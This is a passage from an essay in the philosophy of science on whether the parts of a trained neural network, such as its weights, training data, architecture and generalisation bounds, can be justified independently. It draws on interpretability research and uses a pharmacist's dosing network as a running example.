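Whether the first weight should be 2 or 4 depends on the other weight. Changing only the 2 to a 4 would double the output, but an engineer could correct this just as well by halving the 3 as by restoring the 2. Training adjusts a weight until a small change in either direction, with all the other weights held fixed, would make the whole network perform worse. A trained weight therefore meets a standard only in the sense that it suits the network's overall performance, which is the only standard that premise 3 allows. Climate modellers judge a tuned moisture parameter in much the same way.

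The value of k also depends on the choice of units. It is 0.1 if the analyst measures time in minutes and 6 if she measures it in hours. Rescaling a network is a similar change, since the second network records the hidden unit's value on a scale with twice as many divisions. However, k comes with its unit, and 0.1 per minute and 6 per hour are the same rate. Nobody has said what quantity the hidden unit measures, so there is no unit of measurement to attach to the 2 or the 4. If somebody found out, the rescaling would be as harmless as the change from minutes to hours. The example therefore shows that a weight has no meaning by itself, but it may still play a part in something meaningful.

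This exact trade depends on ReLU, which doubles its output when a positive input doubles. Many networks use activation functions that do not behave this way, but another kind of change works with any activation function. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order, so the output stays the same (apart from rounding). A layer of n units has n! such orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Søgaard points out that this number already exceeds 3.5 million for n = 10. For a layer of 4,096 units, it has about 13,000 digits. Søgaard also points out that it can be hard even to tell whether two networks have learned the same function.

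Reordering is the less worrying of the two examples. It shows that a unit's position means nothing, so nobody could specify in advance what the seventh unit will do. But an engineer could still hope to recognise the unit by its connections, wherever it ended up.

Errors are harder to find by comparison when parameters have no specified meaning. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same function with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. The comparison was informative because both packages were supposed to calculate the same quantity. If one neural network has a 2 where another has a 4, that difference alone gives no reason to think that either contains an error.

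### Representations that nobody designed

Humphreys came to think that networks pose another problem besides the number of steps, which he called *representational opacity*. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs his view. Humphreys held that people build the hardware, write the software and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. These representations are *implicit*, which means that finding out what they refer to requires some inference or transformation, and often nobody knows which one. They are also *distributed*, which means that many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features. Scientific models are more often *local*, with most variables and parameters each standing for one element of the phenomenon.

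A layer with two units can illustrate both properties. Suppose p and q are positive quantities that matter for a prediction, and one unit computes p + q while the other computes p + 2q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the units hold 4 and 5. Neither unit stands for p or for q, and both change whenever either quantity does. Both quantities can still be recovered, because the second value minus the first is q, and twice the first minus the second is p. But someone who saw only a 4 and a 5 would have no reason to try those formulas rather than any others, and a real layer has thousands of units.

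In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist helps choose the variables that a program extracts from brain scans, such as cortical thickness. Psychiatrists know what cortical thickness is and can tell whether the program has measured it correctly. If a neural network constructs its own variables from the pixels, they may have no clear meaning for anyone in the field. Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys raised the possibility that people could never know what some of these representations are.

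Ratti accepts much of this but denies that it pushes scientists out of the process, because they still choose the data, the design and the measures of success. Representational opacity also differs slightly from premise 3. If a unit represents something that people have not identified, a standard for it exists but is unknown, whereas under premise 3 no standard exists. The difference does not help the pharmacist now, because she cannot use a standard that nobody knows, but it matters for whether research could ever improve her position.

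Søgaard reports a related distinction from the philosopher Florian Boge. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity and is unique to deep networks. An engineer could log every adjustment to every weight, and so know how each got its value, without being able to say what any of them contributes to what the network has learned about, say, drug interactions. Søgaard's own argument separates the two questions even more clearly. The random numbers with which training starts could, by extraordinary coincidence, be exactly the weights of some trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, although one of them had not been trained on any data.

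Grünke, in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, argues that opacity does not intrinsically prevent people from gaining knowledge from simulations, but that the opacity of the learned model could be a fundamental obstacle for machine learning. His example is chess programs. A traditional program scores positions partly by rules that people wrote, such as the value of a rook compared with a pawn, and a strong player can dispute any of those values. A neural network program also scores positions, but it has no such list to dispute. In an earlier paper, *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Grünke and Boge ask whether any kind of opacity is unique to simulations or machine learning, or whether all kinds are continuous with what happens elsewhere in science.

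### Opacity and missing meaning can occur separately

The claim that networks are opaque because their weights lack meaning seems wrong, or at least too simple.

Creel divides transparency into three forms. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Any of them can be present without the others. For example, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to record. They can keep only about 100 of the roughly 600 million collisions their detectors register each second. With the weights and the input, they could in principle retrace how a network of moderate size sorted a given collision. They would still lack functional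 transparency, because they would not know the rule by which it sorts them. Functional transparency is the most important form for justifying components, because someone who knew the rule could start to say what each part has to do to follow it.

Søgaard asks which properties of networks are sufficient to make them opaque. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. He calls it *training-opaque* if they cannot tell how its training data led to its parameters. He then considers five common properties of networks:

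- They are large.
- They work with continuous values.
- They are nonlinear.
- They rely on parameters with no defined meaning, which he calls *instrumentality*.
- They learn incrementally, from small batches of data in a particular order.

He tests each property by taking a small model that experts regard as transparent, such as a short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions), adding the property, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and that incremental learning is sufficient for training-opacity unless the order of the data is guaranteed not to matter. The other three properties, including instrumentality, are sufficient for neither.

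This seems to weaken the argument against component justification, which depends on instrumentality. Søgaard's first example does little to weaken it. He says that a hidden unit that combines several inputs is no more mysterious than mass, which combines volume and density. But physicists know what mass is and can check a figure for it on a scale, while hidden units are supposed to lack both a known meaning and such a check. His other example is stronger: researchers traditionally regard clustering methods as transparent, even though these methods sort data into groups that need not correspond to anything in the world.

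Even if Søgaard is completely right, the argument still holds, because we can follow a model without being able to justify its parts. Anyone can see that the network that computes 3 · ReLU(2x) multiplies positive numbers by 6, but the 2 is neither right nor wrong. To decide whether to trust the network, we have to ask whether multiplying by 6 is right, which is a question about the whole network.

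Conversely, a model can be opaque even though each of its parameters has a specified meaning. A *Naive Bayes* classifier, for example, can sort film reviews into positive and negative using the frequency of each word in each kind of review, combining the frequencies as if words occurred independently. Søgaard argues that such a model is inference-opaque if it has millions of parameters, since nobody could keep track of how they add up for a long review. But each parameter has a specification. If 30 of 200 positive reviews contain the word "superb", the parameter for that word should be 0.15, and someone who finds 0.51 there can tell it is a mistake without looking at any outputs. Component justification could therefore get started despite the model's opacity. It might well fail later because words do not occur independently, but the fault would then lie in the composition rule.

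So the number of steps and the absence of a standard are separate obstacles. Justifying components was a way around the number of steps, but there is no standard even for a network as small as the one above.

### Nefdt's puzzle about meaningful parts

Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, raises a similar difficulty from the philosophy of language. According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Nefdt infers that there must be meaningful parts, and that we must be able to identify them to know the meaning of the whole. He argues that networks for language tasks meet neither requirement. We know a network's architecture and functions, but not which parts of the input or the network matter as units of meaning. He finds Newman's advice to break software into modules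 compelling for climate models, but thinks it is especially hard to follow for networks.

Nefdt distinguishes three senses in which a system can be called compositional. In *process* compositionality, the system builds the whole out of meaningful parts. *State* compositionality requires only that the finished whole can be divided into meaningful parts, whether or not the system used them. *Outcome* compositionality concerns the output alone. He adapts an example about a child, Arthur, who has learned that people say "Rain is falling" when it is raining. Arthur also knows "This is an apple", but he cannot understand "This apple is falling". The sentence about rain has meaningful parts, and Arthur may even recognise that it has parts, but he did not arrive at its meaning by combining them.

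Tests of a network's answers are evidence about outcomes. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave networks tasks that required systematic rules of combination, and concluded from the networks' failures that they were not compositional. Nefdt objects that neither success nor failure on such tasks establishes how the network works inside. Component justification needs something like process compositionality, because if the meaningful parts a researcher identifies play no role in producing the output, showing that they are correct gives the pharmacist no reason to believe the recommendation.

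Nefdt's argument supports a weaker conclusion than premise 3. He allows that networks may use compositional rules, but says their opacity prevents us from finding out. Our inability to identify the parts is a reason to think the second requirement fails, but the parts may still exist. Some of his evidence also concerns networks in training, whose weights keep changing. A trained network's weights usually stay fixed during use, so a researcher can examine the same unit repeatedly.

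He also suggests a partial solution, training different networks on the same data and looking for structure they share. One tool is *ablation*, in which researchers remove a component and measure what the network can no longer do. But he notes that Meyes and colleagues found a network could recover from such a removal after one further round of training, which makes it harder to say that the lost component had a distinct function.

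### Fictions in simulations

Many simulation parameters have no specified meaning, although the argument so far has assumed they do in contrasting simulations with networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parameterizations in climate models contain non-physical parameters whose values may depend on considerations outside both mathematics and theory. Winsberg includes fictions among the things a simulation's results depend on. Ratti, who contrasts scientific models with networks, concedes that models have parts that refer to nothing, such as infinite populations.

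One of these fictions is artificial viscosity. A shock wave in a gas is much thinner than the cells of the simulation's grid, and the sudden jump can cause wild oscillations in the results. Modellers therefore give the simulated gas far more viscosity at the shock than the real gas has, which spreads the shock over a few cells. Winsberg's best-known example comes from simulations of cracks in silicon. The modellers use quantum mechanics for the atoms near the tip of the crack and simpler laws for those farther away. At the border, the quantum calculation would leave some atoms with unattached bonds, so the modellers attach them to fictional "silogen" atoms, which have some properties of silicon and some of hydrogen.

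Neither fiction describes anything, but each has a function that someone can state and check. The smeared shock should still travel at the right speed and leave the right pressure behind it, and the smearing should shrink as the grid gets finer. The silogen atoms should make the quantum region behave as if the crystal continued beyond it. These components can meet premise 1 because a specification may state what a component should do instead of what it stands for, but they give little support to a defense of networks.

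Tuned parameters help her more, as do kludges, which Creel compares to the patch on a tyre. When modellers set a cloud parameter by looking at the behaviour of the whole model, they have no better standard for its value than there is for a network's weight. To that extent, simulations and networks differ in degree, and anyone who accepts the argument against networks must also accept it against these parts of simulations.

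Neural networks still differ considerably in degree from climate models. A climate model combines tuned parameters with equations of motion that physicists can check separately. Even a tuned parameter usually has a known place in a formula. If it controls how much moisture the air takes up, a modeller can at least tell that a negative value would be absurd. In a network with a billion weights, practically all the parameters have as little specified meaning as the least understood ones in the climate model, and a negative weight is no more suspect than a positive one.

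Climate scientists also use neural networks as sub-models in climate models, for processes such as convection. Suzanne Kawamleh studied several cases and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the method is promising but doubts that it is as reliable as models based on physical causes. A convection network has a specification, since it is supposed to return the effects of convection for a given state of the air, and scientists can compare its output with observations or a finer simulation. Its individual weights have no specification, so whether a part has a standard can depend on how large the part is.

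### From single weights to larger units

The argument is most vulnerable at the step from 4 to 5. Even if no single weight has a standard of its own, a group of weights may have one. A single transistor in a calculator does not stand for a number or an operation, but a half-adder made of transistors adds correctly or incorrectly. An engineer designed the half-adder to do this, whereas nobody designed the inside of a network. But premise 1 requires only that someone could state the standard without appealing to the system's output, not that anyone stated it before the system existed.

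In the rescaling example, the weights 2 and 3 can change without changing the function, as long as their product stays 6. Nefdt proposes looking for shared structure, borrowing from physics the idea that what stays the same under such changes is a better guide to a theory's real content than what varies. By that test, only the product is a candidate for having a meaning.

Suppose the hidden unit is in the pharmacist's language model, x is the patient's weight in kilograms, and the unit contributes 6x to the next layer. If researchers could show that the network uses 6x as the standard dose of a drug in milligrams, we could check the 6 against a handbook. The handbook's figure would be a standard for the pair of weights that we could apply without consulting the network's final recommendation. Without that evidence, 6 is more stable than 2 or 3 but no easier to assess.

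The argument therefore rules out component justification only if no larger unit in a trained network has a standard either. Rescaling and reordering do not support this further premise, and neither does the distributed representation of p and q, where a simple combination of two meaningless units gave a meaningful quantity. The premise is a claim about what researchers can find in actual networks, and those who look for features and circuits believe they have found units of the right kind.

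## Justifying the data, architecture and training procedure

If no standard applies to the weights themselves, one could try to justify the components that produced them. People collected the training examples, decided on the right answer for each, chose the network's layout and wrote the program that adjusted the weights.

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a small network to do part of the pharmacist's job. It reads a patient's record and outputs whether the combination of medicines calls for a lower dose. People chose its *loss function*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and its *optimiser*, the rule for changing the weights to reduce that error.

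| Component | What it is supposed to do | How someone could find a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Represent the patients for whom staff will use the network | Compare ages, illnesses and medicines in the two groups |
| Labels | Give the answer a panel of pharmacologists would give | Ask a second panel to label a sample again |
| Architecture | Be able to express the kind of rule the task needs | Train it on made-up cases with a known rule |
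| Loss function | Count errors according to how much they matter | Work out a few cases by hand |
| Optimiser | Bring the loss down | Plot the loss during training |
| Training code | Carry out all of this as written | Inspect it, and compare it with hand calculations |

Someone could find any of these faults without looking at what the network recommends for a new patient. For example, a network with a single weight w, an input of 3 and a right answer of 5 might have the loss (3w − 5)². At w = 2 the loss is 1, and by calculus it should rise at a rate of 6 per unit of w. An engineer can check this by increasing w to 2.001, which raises the loss to 1.006009, a rate of 6.009 per unit. If the training code computes a rate of −6 or 60, it has a bug.

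Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that neural networks have an advantage over the objects physicists study. They consist entirely of mathematics and code, so there is no gap between the real thing and a theorist's model of it. Nguyen adds that in practice theory predicts little about them, because they have so many parameters, their functions are deeply nested and real data are messy. So the hospitals may have good reasons to trust every row of the table and still not know what kind of network training will produce.

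### Ratti on epistemic control

Ratti's reply to Humphreys depends on choices like these. He adapts an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, where Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what it takes for people to have meaningful control over a machine. According to Ratti, scientists have *epistemic control* over an instrument, a method or a whole project to the extent that it meets two conditions.

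- *Tracking*: it responds to the standards of evidence and method that the relevant scientists accept, and they can establish that it does.
- *Tracing*: at least one scientist can follow how it works, in terms that the discipline accepts.

His example is the polymerase chain reaction, which copies stretches of DNA. Biologists can align each step with current benchmarks and say how the final product came about.

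A network's internal representations do badly on both conditions, but Ratti argues that they are only one part of the system and that human standards shape the rest. Scientists have to make vague standards precise. They all want a representative data set, for example, but they have to decide whether it should represent social groups, ethnic groups or types of scanner. They also have to choose between standards that conflict. Including records from a poorly served area may make the data set more representative but leave it full of gaps.

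The choice of a performance measure shows how much can depend on such decisions. Ratti mentions the F-beta measure, which combines *precision* P (the share of alarms that are correct) with *recall* R (the share of real dangers that set off an alarm):

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

The number β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. Suppose one network has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, and another has 0.8 and 0.6. With β = 1 the second network scores higher (0.69 against 0.64), but with β = 2 the first does (0.78 against 0.63). A pharmacologist who knows what a missed drug interaction does to a patient can give reasons for preferring β = 2, though no calculation can settle which value is right.

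This is a good argument against the claim that machine learning leaves people with no control, but it gives much less support to any particular output. Ratti calls the control partial and says it improves the chances of spotting a problem, though it does not guarantee success. His examples are mostly about data sets and performance measures. One could extend them to the loss function, optimiser and code, which engineers can track and trace at least as well. But even complete control over all six components would not supply the composition rule.

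Ratti also argues that opacity matters only for some goals. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot turn a large model into an explanation of how a tumour develops. They can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements. This seems right, but the evidence here comes from checking the outputs, and justifying the components was supposed to help when nobody can check them.

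### A generalisation bound as the composition rule

In the cooling-body example, a theorem about Euler's method connected the components to the result. The closest equivalent for a network is a *generalisation bound*, a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new cases than on its training examples.

Such a limit is necessary because training uses the examples to choose the model. If 1,024 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person's chance of guessing the next ten is still only 1 in 1,024. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the problem as using the same data twice, once to pick a promising function and once to estimate its accuracy. The more candidate functions there are, the more the estimate is likely to overstate the accuracy of the one chosen.

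The simplest bound applies to a finite set of models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

- H is the set of models that training could have produced. Someone must fix it before seeing the data. |H| is the number of models in it, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- n is the number of training examples. They must be independent draws from the same source as the future cases.
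- δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.
- The gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the n examples and its error rate on new cases from that source.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability of a gap larger than ε by 2e^(−2nε²) for one model fixed in advance. The probability that at least one of |H| models has such a gap is at most |H| times this bound. Setting 2|H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

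Suppose the hospitals have 50,000 records and choose δ = 0.05. If the network has one million weights of 32 bits each, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. The gap is then at most

√((22,180,710 + 3.7) / 100,000) ≈ 14.9.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the hospitals learn nothing from a limit of 14.9. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. But suppose someone can describe the trained network completely in 1,000 bits. There are only 2^1,000 descriptions of that length, so ln|H| is about 693 and the gap is at most 0.08. If the network is wrong on 2 per cent of the training records, the hospitals can be 95 per cent confident that it will be wrong on no more than about 10 per cent of new ones. To get the same limit for all networks with a million weights, they would need about 1.6 billion records.

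The hospitals must choose the code that turns bits into networks before they see the data. Otherwise they could train a network of any size, assign it the code "1" and claim to have described it in one bit.

The optimiser and the loss function do not appear in the formula. The bound holds however the hospitals found the network, even if they took it from a rival or guessed it, so they can use it without justifying these two components. A poor optimiser would probably leave them with a high error rate on the training records, though. They do have to justify how they sampled the records. They also have to justify the labels, because "wrong" here means only that the network disagrees with the label. The other premises are the length of the network's description and its measured error on the training records. Both are facts about the finished network, so the hospitals can't apply this composition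 rule until they have the network, whereas the analyst could apply the theorem about Euler's method before running her program.

### Networks that fitted random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published experiments that clearly illustrated the problem with networks. They trained standard image-classifying networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. One of their data sets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The networks still learned to give practically every training image its random label, but on new images they did no better than chance, which for CIFAR-10 is an error rate of about 90 per cent. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network classified most new images correctly.

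The architecture, the optimiser and the number of images were the same in both cases. A bound calculated from these alone would therefore have to allow a gap of about 0.9. Grote and colleagues make the same point about networks trained on pure noise, which fit the training sample very well but fail on new data. They see this as confirming learning theory, according to which a network's success on the training data does not guarantee success on new data without a limit on what the network can fit.

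Description length does distinguish the two cases. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels, each with ten possibilities, must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. It can't be described in 1,000 bits, and with 166,000 the formula gives a limit of 1.07, which correctly guarantees nothing. The network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, because real images of cats have features in common.

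### Bounds for actual networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST. They used *PAC-Bayes* theory, which places a probability distribution on models before anyone sees the data, instead of counting them. The bound gets weaker the further training moves that distribution. Their network was stochastic, meaning that it drew its weights at random from a distribution instead of having fixed ones. Later work produced bounds for large language models, but only for compressed versions. One such bound covers a copy of LLaMA 2 with two bits per weight, but need not hold for the original.

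Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound the original network's error rate by training a simpler *surrogate*, for which they can prove a good bound, and counting how often the two networks disagree on a separate set of unlabelled examples. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's bound was 20.15 per cent and disagreement added about 15 percentage points, which gave a bound of 35.06 per cent for the original. A surrogate based on PAC-Bayes lowered this to 28.13 per cent. An older kind of bound, calculated from the size of the weights, was about 4 × 10²¹ per cent for the same network.

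*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds in bits per token for two language models. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary scores 15.62 bits.

| Model and task | Measured | Guaranteed | Random guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.50% error | 3.45% | 90% | Bazinet and colleagues |
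| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5.84% error | 28.13% | 90% | Bazinet and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small, next token | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits | *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* |
| Gemma-2B, next token | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits | *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* |

A non-vacuous bound can still be nearly useless. A score of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 29,000 tokens, whereas GPT-2's measured score is equivalent to guessing among about 165. The image results are better, but the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate has a description of about 30 bytes because Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the training images and counted only the later adjustments. Those adjustments improved the surrogate marginally if at all, so the bound comes close to an ordinary test on images it had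 not seen. Their lowest figures, 1.79 per cent for MNIST and 17.36 per cent for CIFAR-10, explicitly rely on such a test.

The most encouraging results are for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They trained it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as 456,285 mathematics questions and about 2.5 million requests to turn a question into a database query. They first trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then a "student" to imitate it while changing very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy.

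Their bound has the same form as the worked example. It replaces ln|H| with C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the number of bits needed to describe the student's changes, and adds some smaller terms to allow for the randomness in the model's answers. In four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In three of the four, the main statistical penalty was 7 or 8 points, which by the simple formula corresponds to a description of about a kilobyte.

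This is real progress because the bounds are tight enough to matter to someone deciding whether to use the model. But they cover only the last stage of training. The four billion original weights add nothing to C because they are part of the code, which has to be fixed without looking at the data. If the original model had already been trained on some of the 456,285 questions, the guarantee would not strictly apply. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown the compression works for much larger models.

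Even a tight bound limits only the rate of error. Scorzato argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that data alone never settle a prediction, because infinitely many models fit them. A network's predictions also depend on its architecture and, unless there is evidence to the contrary, on details such as its initial weights. Suppose the hospitals train two networks that differ only in their random initial weights, each with a guaranteed error rate of at most 8 per cent. The two can disagree on up to 16 per cent of patients. If the pharmacist's patient is one of them, the same data, code and theorem support both answers equally well, and at least one is wrong.

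### Physics in the training material

When a neural network is trained on data from a simulation, whatever supports the simulation may also support the trained network. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss such a case in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world. It samples a black hole's radio emission at so few points that many images fit the data, so every imaging method needs assumptions. The standard methods use general ones, such as that the image is smooth. A newer method called PRIMO fills the gaps in the data using patterns it learns from 30,720 snapshots of black holes, simulated with general relativity and the physics of hot plasma. In 2023 it produced a sharper image of M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. PRIMO is not a neural network, but a network could learn from the same snapshots.

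General relativity has plenty of support that does not come from this telescope, so the training material seems to have the kind of independent justification that weights lack. How much this helps depends on the black hole. For M87*, a clear class of simulations reproduces what astronomers observe. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the telescope's scientists compared their simulations with eleven observational constraints. Six simulations passed at first, but each failed at least one constraint when run for longer, so none passed them all. The scientists could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that these simulations are themselves opaque, and that any method trained on them inherits the problem. They find the simulations' opacity more troubling than that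 of machine learning.

Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless think that astronomers can rely on opaque methods. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and the scientists should keep track of any biases they introduce. They should also test the method where other methods have already given results. Where there are no such results, they should trust it only if independent methods agree with it. PRIMO does well on some of these points. It can reconstruct simulated black holes whose spin differs from the one assumed in training, and it gives accurate images even when it is trained on random blobs instead of physics, though less efficiently. But its training set assumes a mass for M87* that comes partly from an earlier image based on the same observations, so agreement with that image is weaker evidence than it seems. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on details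 finer than the telescope can resolve.

In this case, good physics in the training data is a reason to trust the result, but Doboszewski and Elder do not think it is enough without checks on the outputs.

They also describe a case in which such a check failed. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained models on about a million simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains. The models could estimate this to within about 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. But models trained on one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, could not do so for galaxies from another, SIMBA, or vice versa. Both sets were serious attempts to simulate the same universe. The models may have picked up something peculiar to each set, but they are opaque, so it is hard to find out what.

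### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the subject and does not hold elsewhere. Grote and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies diseases using annotations in the margins of medical images.

The hospitals' network could do something similar. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients need a lower dose, and that most of these patients attend a specialist clinic whose records carry a printed header. The header appears on 95 of those 100 records and on 45 of the other 900. A network that uses only the header will classify 950 of the 1,000 patients correctly. The pharmacist's records have no headers, so the network will classify all her patients as not needing a lower dose. Its error rate will rise only from 5 to 10 per cent, but it will miss all 100 patients who need a lower dose instead of 5.

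The records in this example are genuine, the labels are correct and the code has no bugs. The generalisation bound is also true, since it concerns records from the same source. Bounds based on description length are tighter for simpler rules, and a shortcut is often simpler than the true rule. A rule about a header is very short, so the bound will be tight.

A defender of this approach can correctly reply that one component was faulty, because the data did not represent the patients for whom staff would use the network, as they were supposed to. But this makes the specification of the data less independent than it looked in the table. No data set resembles future cases in every respect, and which differences matter depends partly on what the network has learned. The hospitals compared ages, illnesses and medicines, and had no reason to compare headers until they knew that the network used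 them.

The defender can also say that engineers know how to deal with shortcuts. They can remove the headers before training or collect records from places that don't print them. They can test the finished network by adding a header to a record and seeing whether the answer changes, or by trying it on labelled records from pharmacies. A team that has used these methods has a much better case than one that hasn't. But according to Grote and colleagues, making a model robust typically takes trial and error, including continuous retraining. People often know too little about causes to say whether a statistical pattern is spurious. A sound pattern can also later stop working, as when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value.

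Scientists can remove a header, or test for its effect, only if somebody has thought of headers. Ratti doubts that scientists can generally anticipate shortcuts, because what a network uses often can't be described in terms that people understand. Trying the network on pharmacy records would expose this shortcut even if nobody had thought of it, but only because those records happen to lack the header. If the pharmacy printed the header too, the network would pass the test and then fail when somebody redesigned the form. To find such a shortcut beforehand, someone would have to discover what the network is responding to.

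## The case that components can be recovered after training

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a trained network to find out what it responds to, so they might discover that it responds to the header before anyone redesigns the form. They might also find larger units that have the standard a single weight lacks, which would defeat the argument against component justification.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such research back to well before today's language models. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers soon found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had specified such units in the training program.

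### Functions that nobody assigned

The heart has no label stating its function either, but in 1628 the physician William Harvey argued that it pumps blood round the body in a circuit. He estimated how much blood leaves the heart at each beat and calculated that in half an hour this added up to more blood than the body contains, so the same blood had to be coming back. He also tied bands round people's arms. A very tight band closed the arteries, and the hand went cold. When he loosened the band enough to open the arteries but not the veins, the hand swelled with blood.

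A resting adult's heart should pump about five litres of blood a minute. A doctor who measures one litre can say that the heart is failing without waiting to see whether the patient collapses. The doctor can apply this standard to the heart alone, even though Harvey had to study the whole body to discover what the heart does. Premise 1 of the argument against component justification requires only that a component can be checked on its own in this way.

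Philosophers disagree about what gives an undesigned part its function. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, in different ways, appeal to history. On their accounts, the heart's function is to pump rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why hearts have persisted. Robert Cummins thinks a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain, regardless of the part's history.

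A trained network can have functional parts on both the historical view and Cummins's. Training preserves an arrangement of weights because it lowers the error. This is roughly the kind of history the historical view requires, though it consists of adjustments to one network rather than many generations. Cummins requires only that the arrangement contribute to what the network can do now. The historical view makes it easier to say that a part is faulty, since a part can fail to do what it persisted for. If a part stops contributing, Cummins needs some other ground for saying that it should.

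A critic could reply that training selects only for low error in the whole network, so premise 3 still holds. But natural selection likewise favours only survival and reproduction, and biologists still say the kidney has a function of its own. It helps the animal survive by filtering blood, and they can measure how well it filters. The question is whether a network's parts also make distinct contributions that someone can identify and measure.

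*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends studying complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would coordinate their work over a long period, dividing the system into functional parts and manipulating them in experiments. This takes much more time and labour than applying separate techniques, such as highlighting the words that influenced one output, but the paper argues that those techniques are unlikely to produce an understanding of the whole.

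### Decompose, localise, recompose

Philosophers of biology have described how scientists discover mechanisms, and Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence) applies their account to neural networks. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. Researchers *decompose* a mechanism by dividing its behaviour into simpler operations and its structure into candidate parts. They *localise* an operation by showing that a particular part performs it. They may then *recompose* the mechanism by building a model from the identified parts and operations and checking whether it behaves like the original.

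His clearest example comes from Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), who studied neurons that respond to curved edges in an image classifier, InceptionV1. They displayed the weights leading into each neuron as pictures, labelled the neurons and sorted those in the first five convolutional layers into families. This let them trace the connections from neurons that detect simple stripes to neurons that detect short lines, and then to detectors of longer lines and early curves, whose outputs the full curve detectors combine.

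The researchers then took a blank network and set its weights by hand to follow this plan. When they gave it the same artificial images as InceptionV1, its curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. This is a stricter test than offering a plausible interpretation of the pictures, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have produced bad curve detectors. The result shows that the mechanism they described can detect curves, though it leaves open whether a different mechanism could also do so.

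Rabiza considers an objection from philosophers who think a mechanistic explanation must include physical detail. A network usually has no physical nodes, since a computer simulates it by multiplying arrays of numbers. He replies that one can describe what a part does without specifying the hardware. Philosophers call such a description a mechanism sketch. The omission matters little here, because the pharmacist doubts the network's advice, not the chips that ran it.

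Rabiza also answers Creel, who expected a map of a deep network's subcomponents to be of little use because the network's functional units are tiny, simple and numerous. He says this is true of neurons, but that researchers have since found better units.

### Why single neurons make poor components

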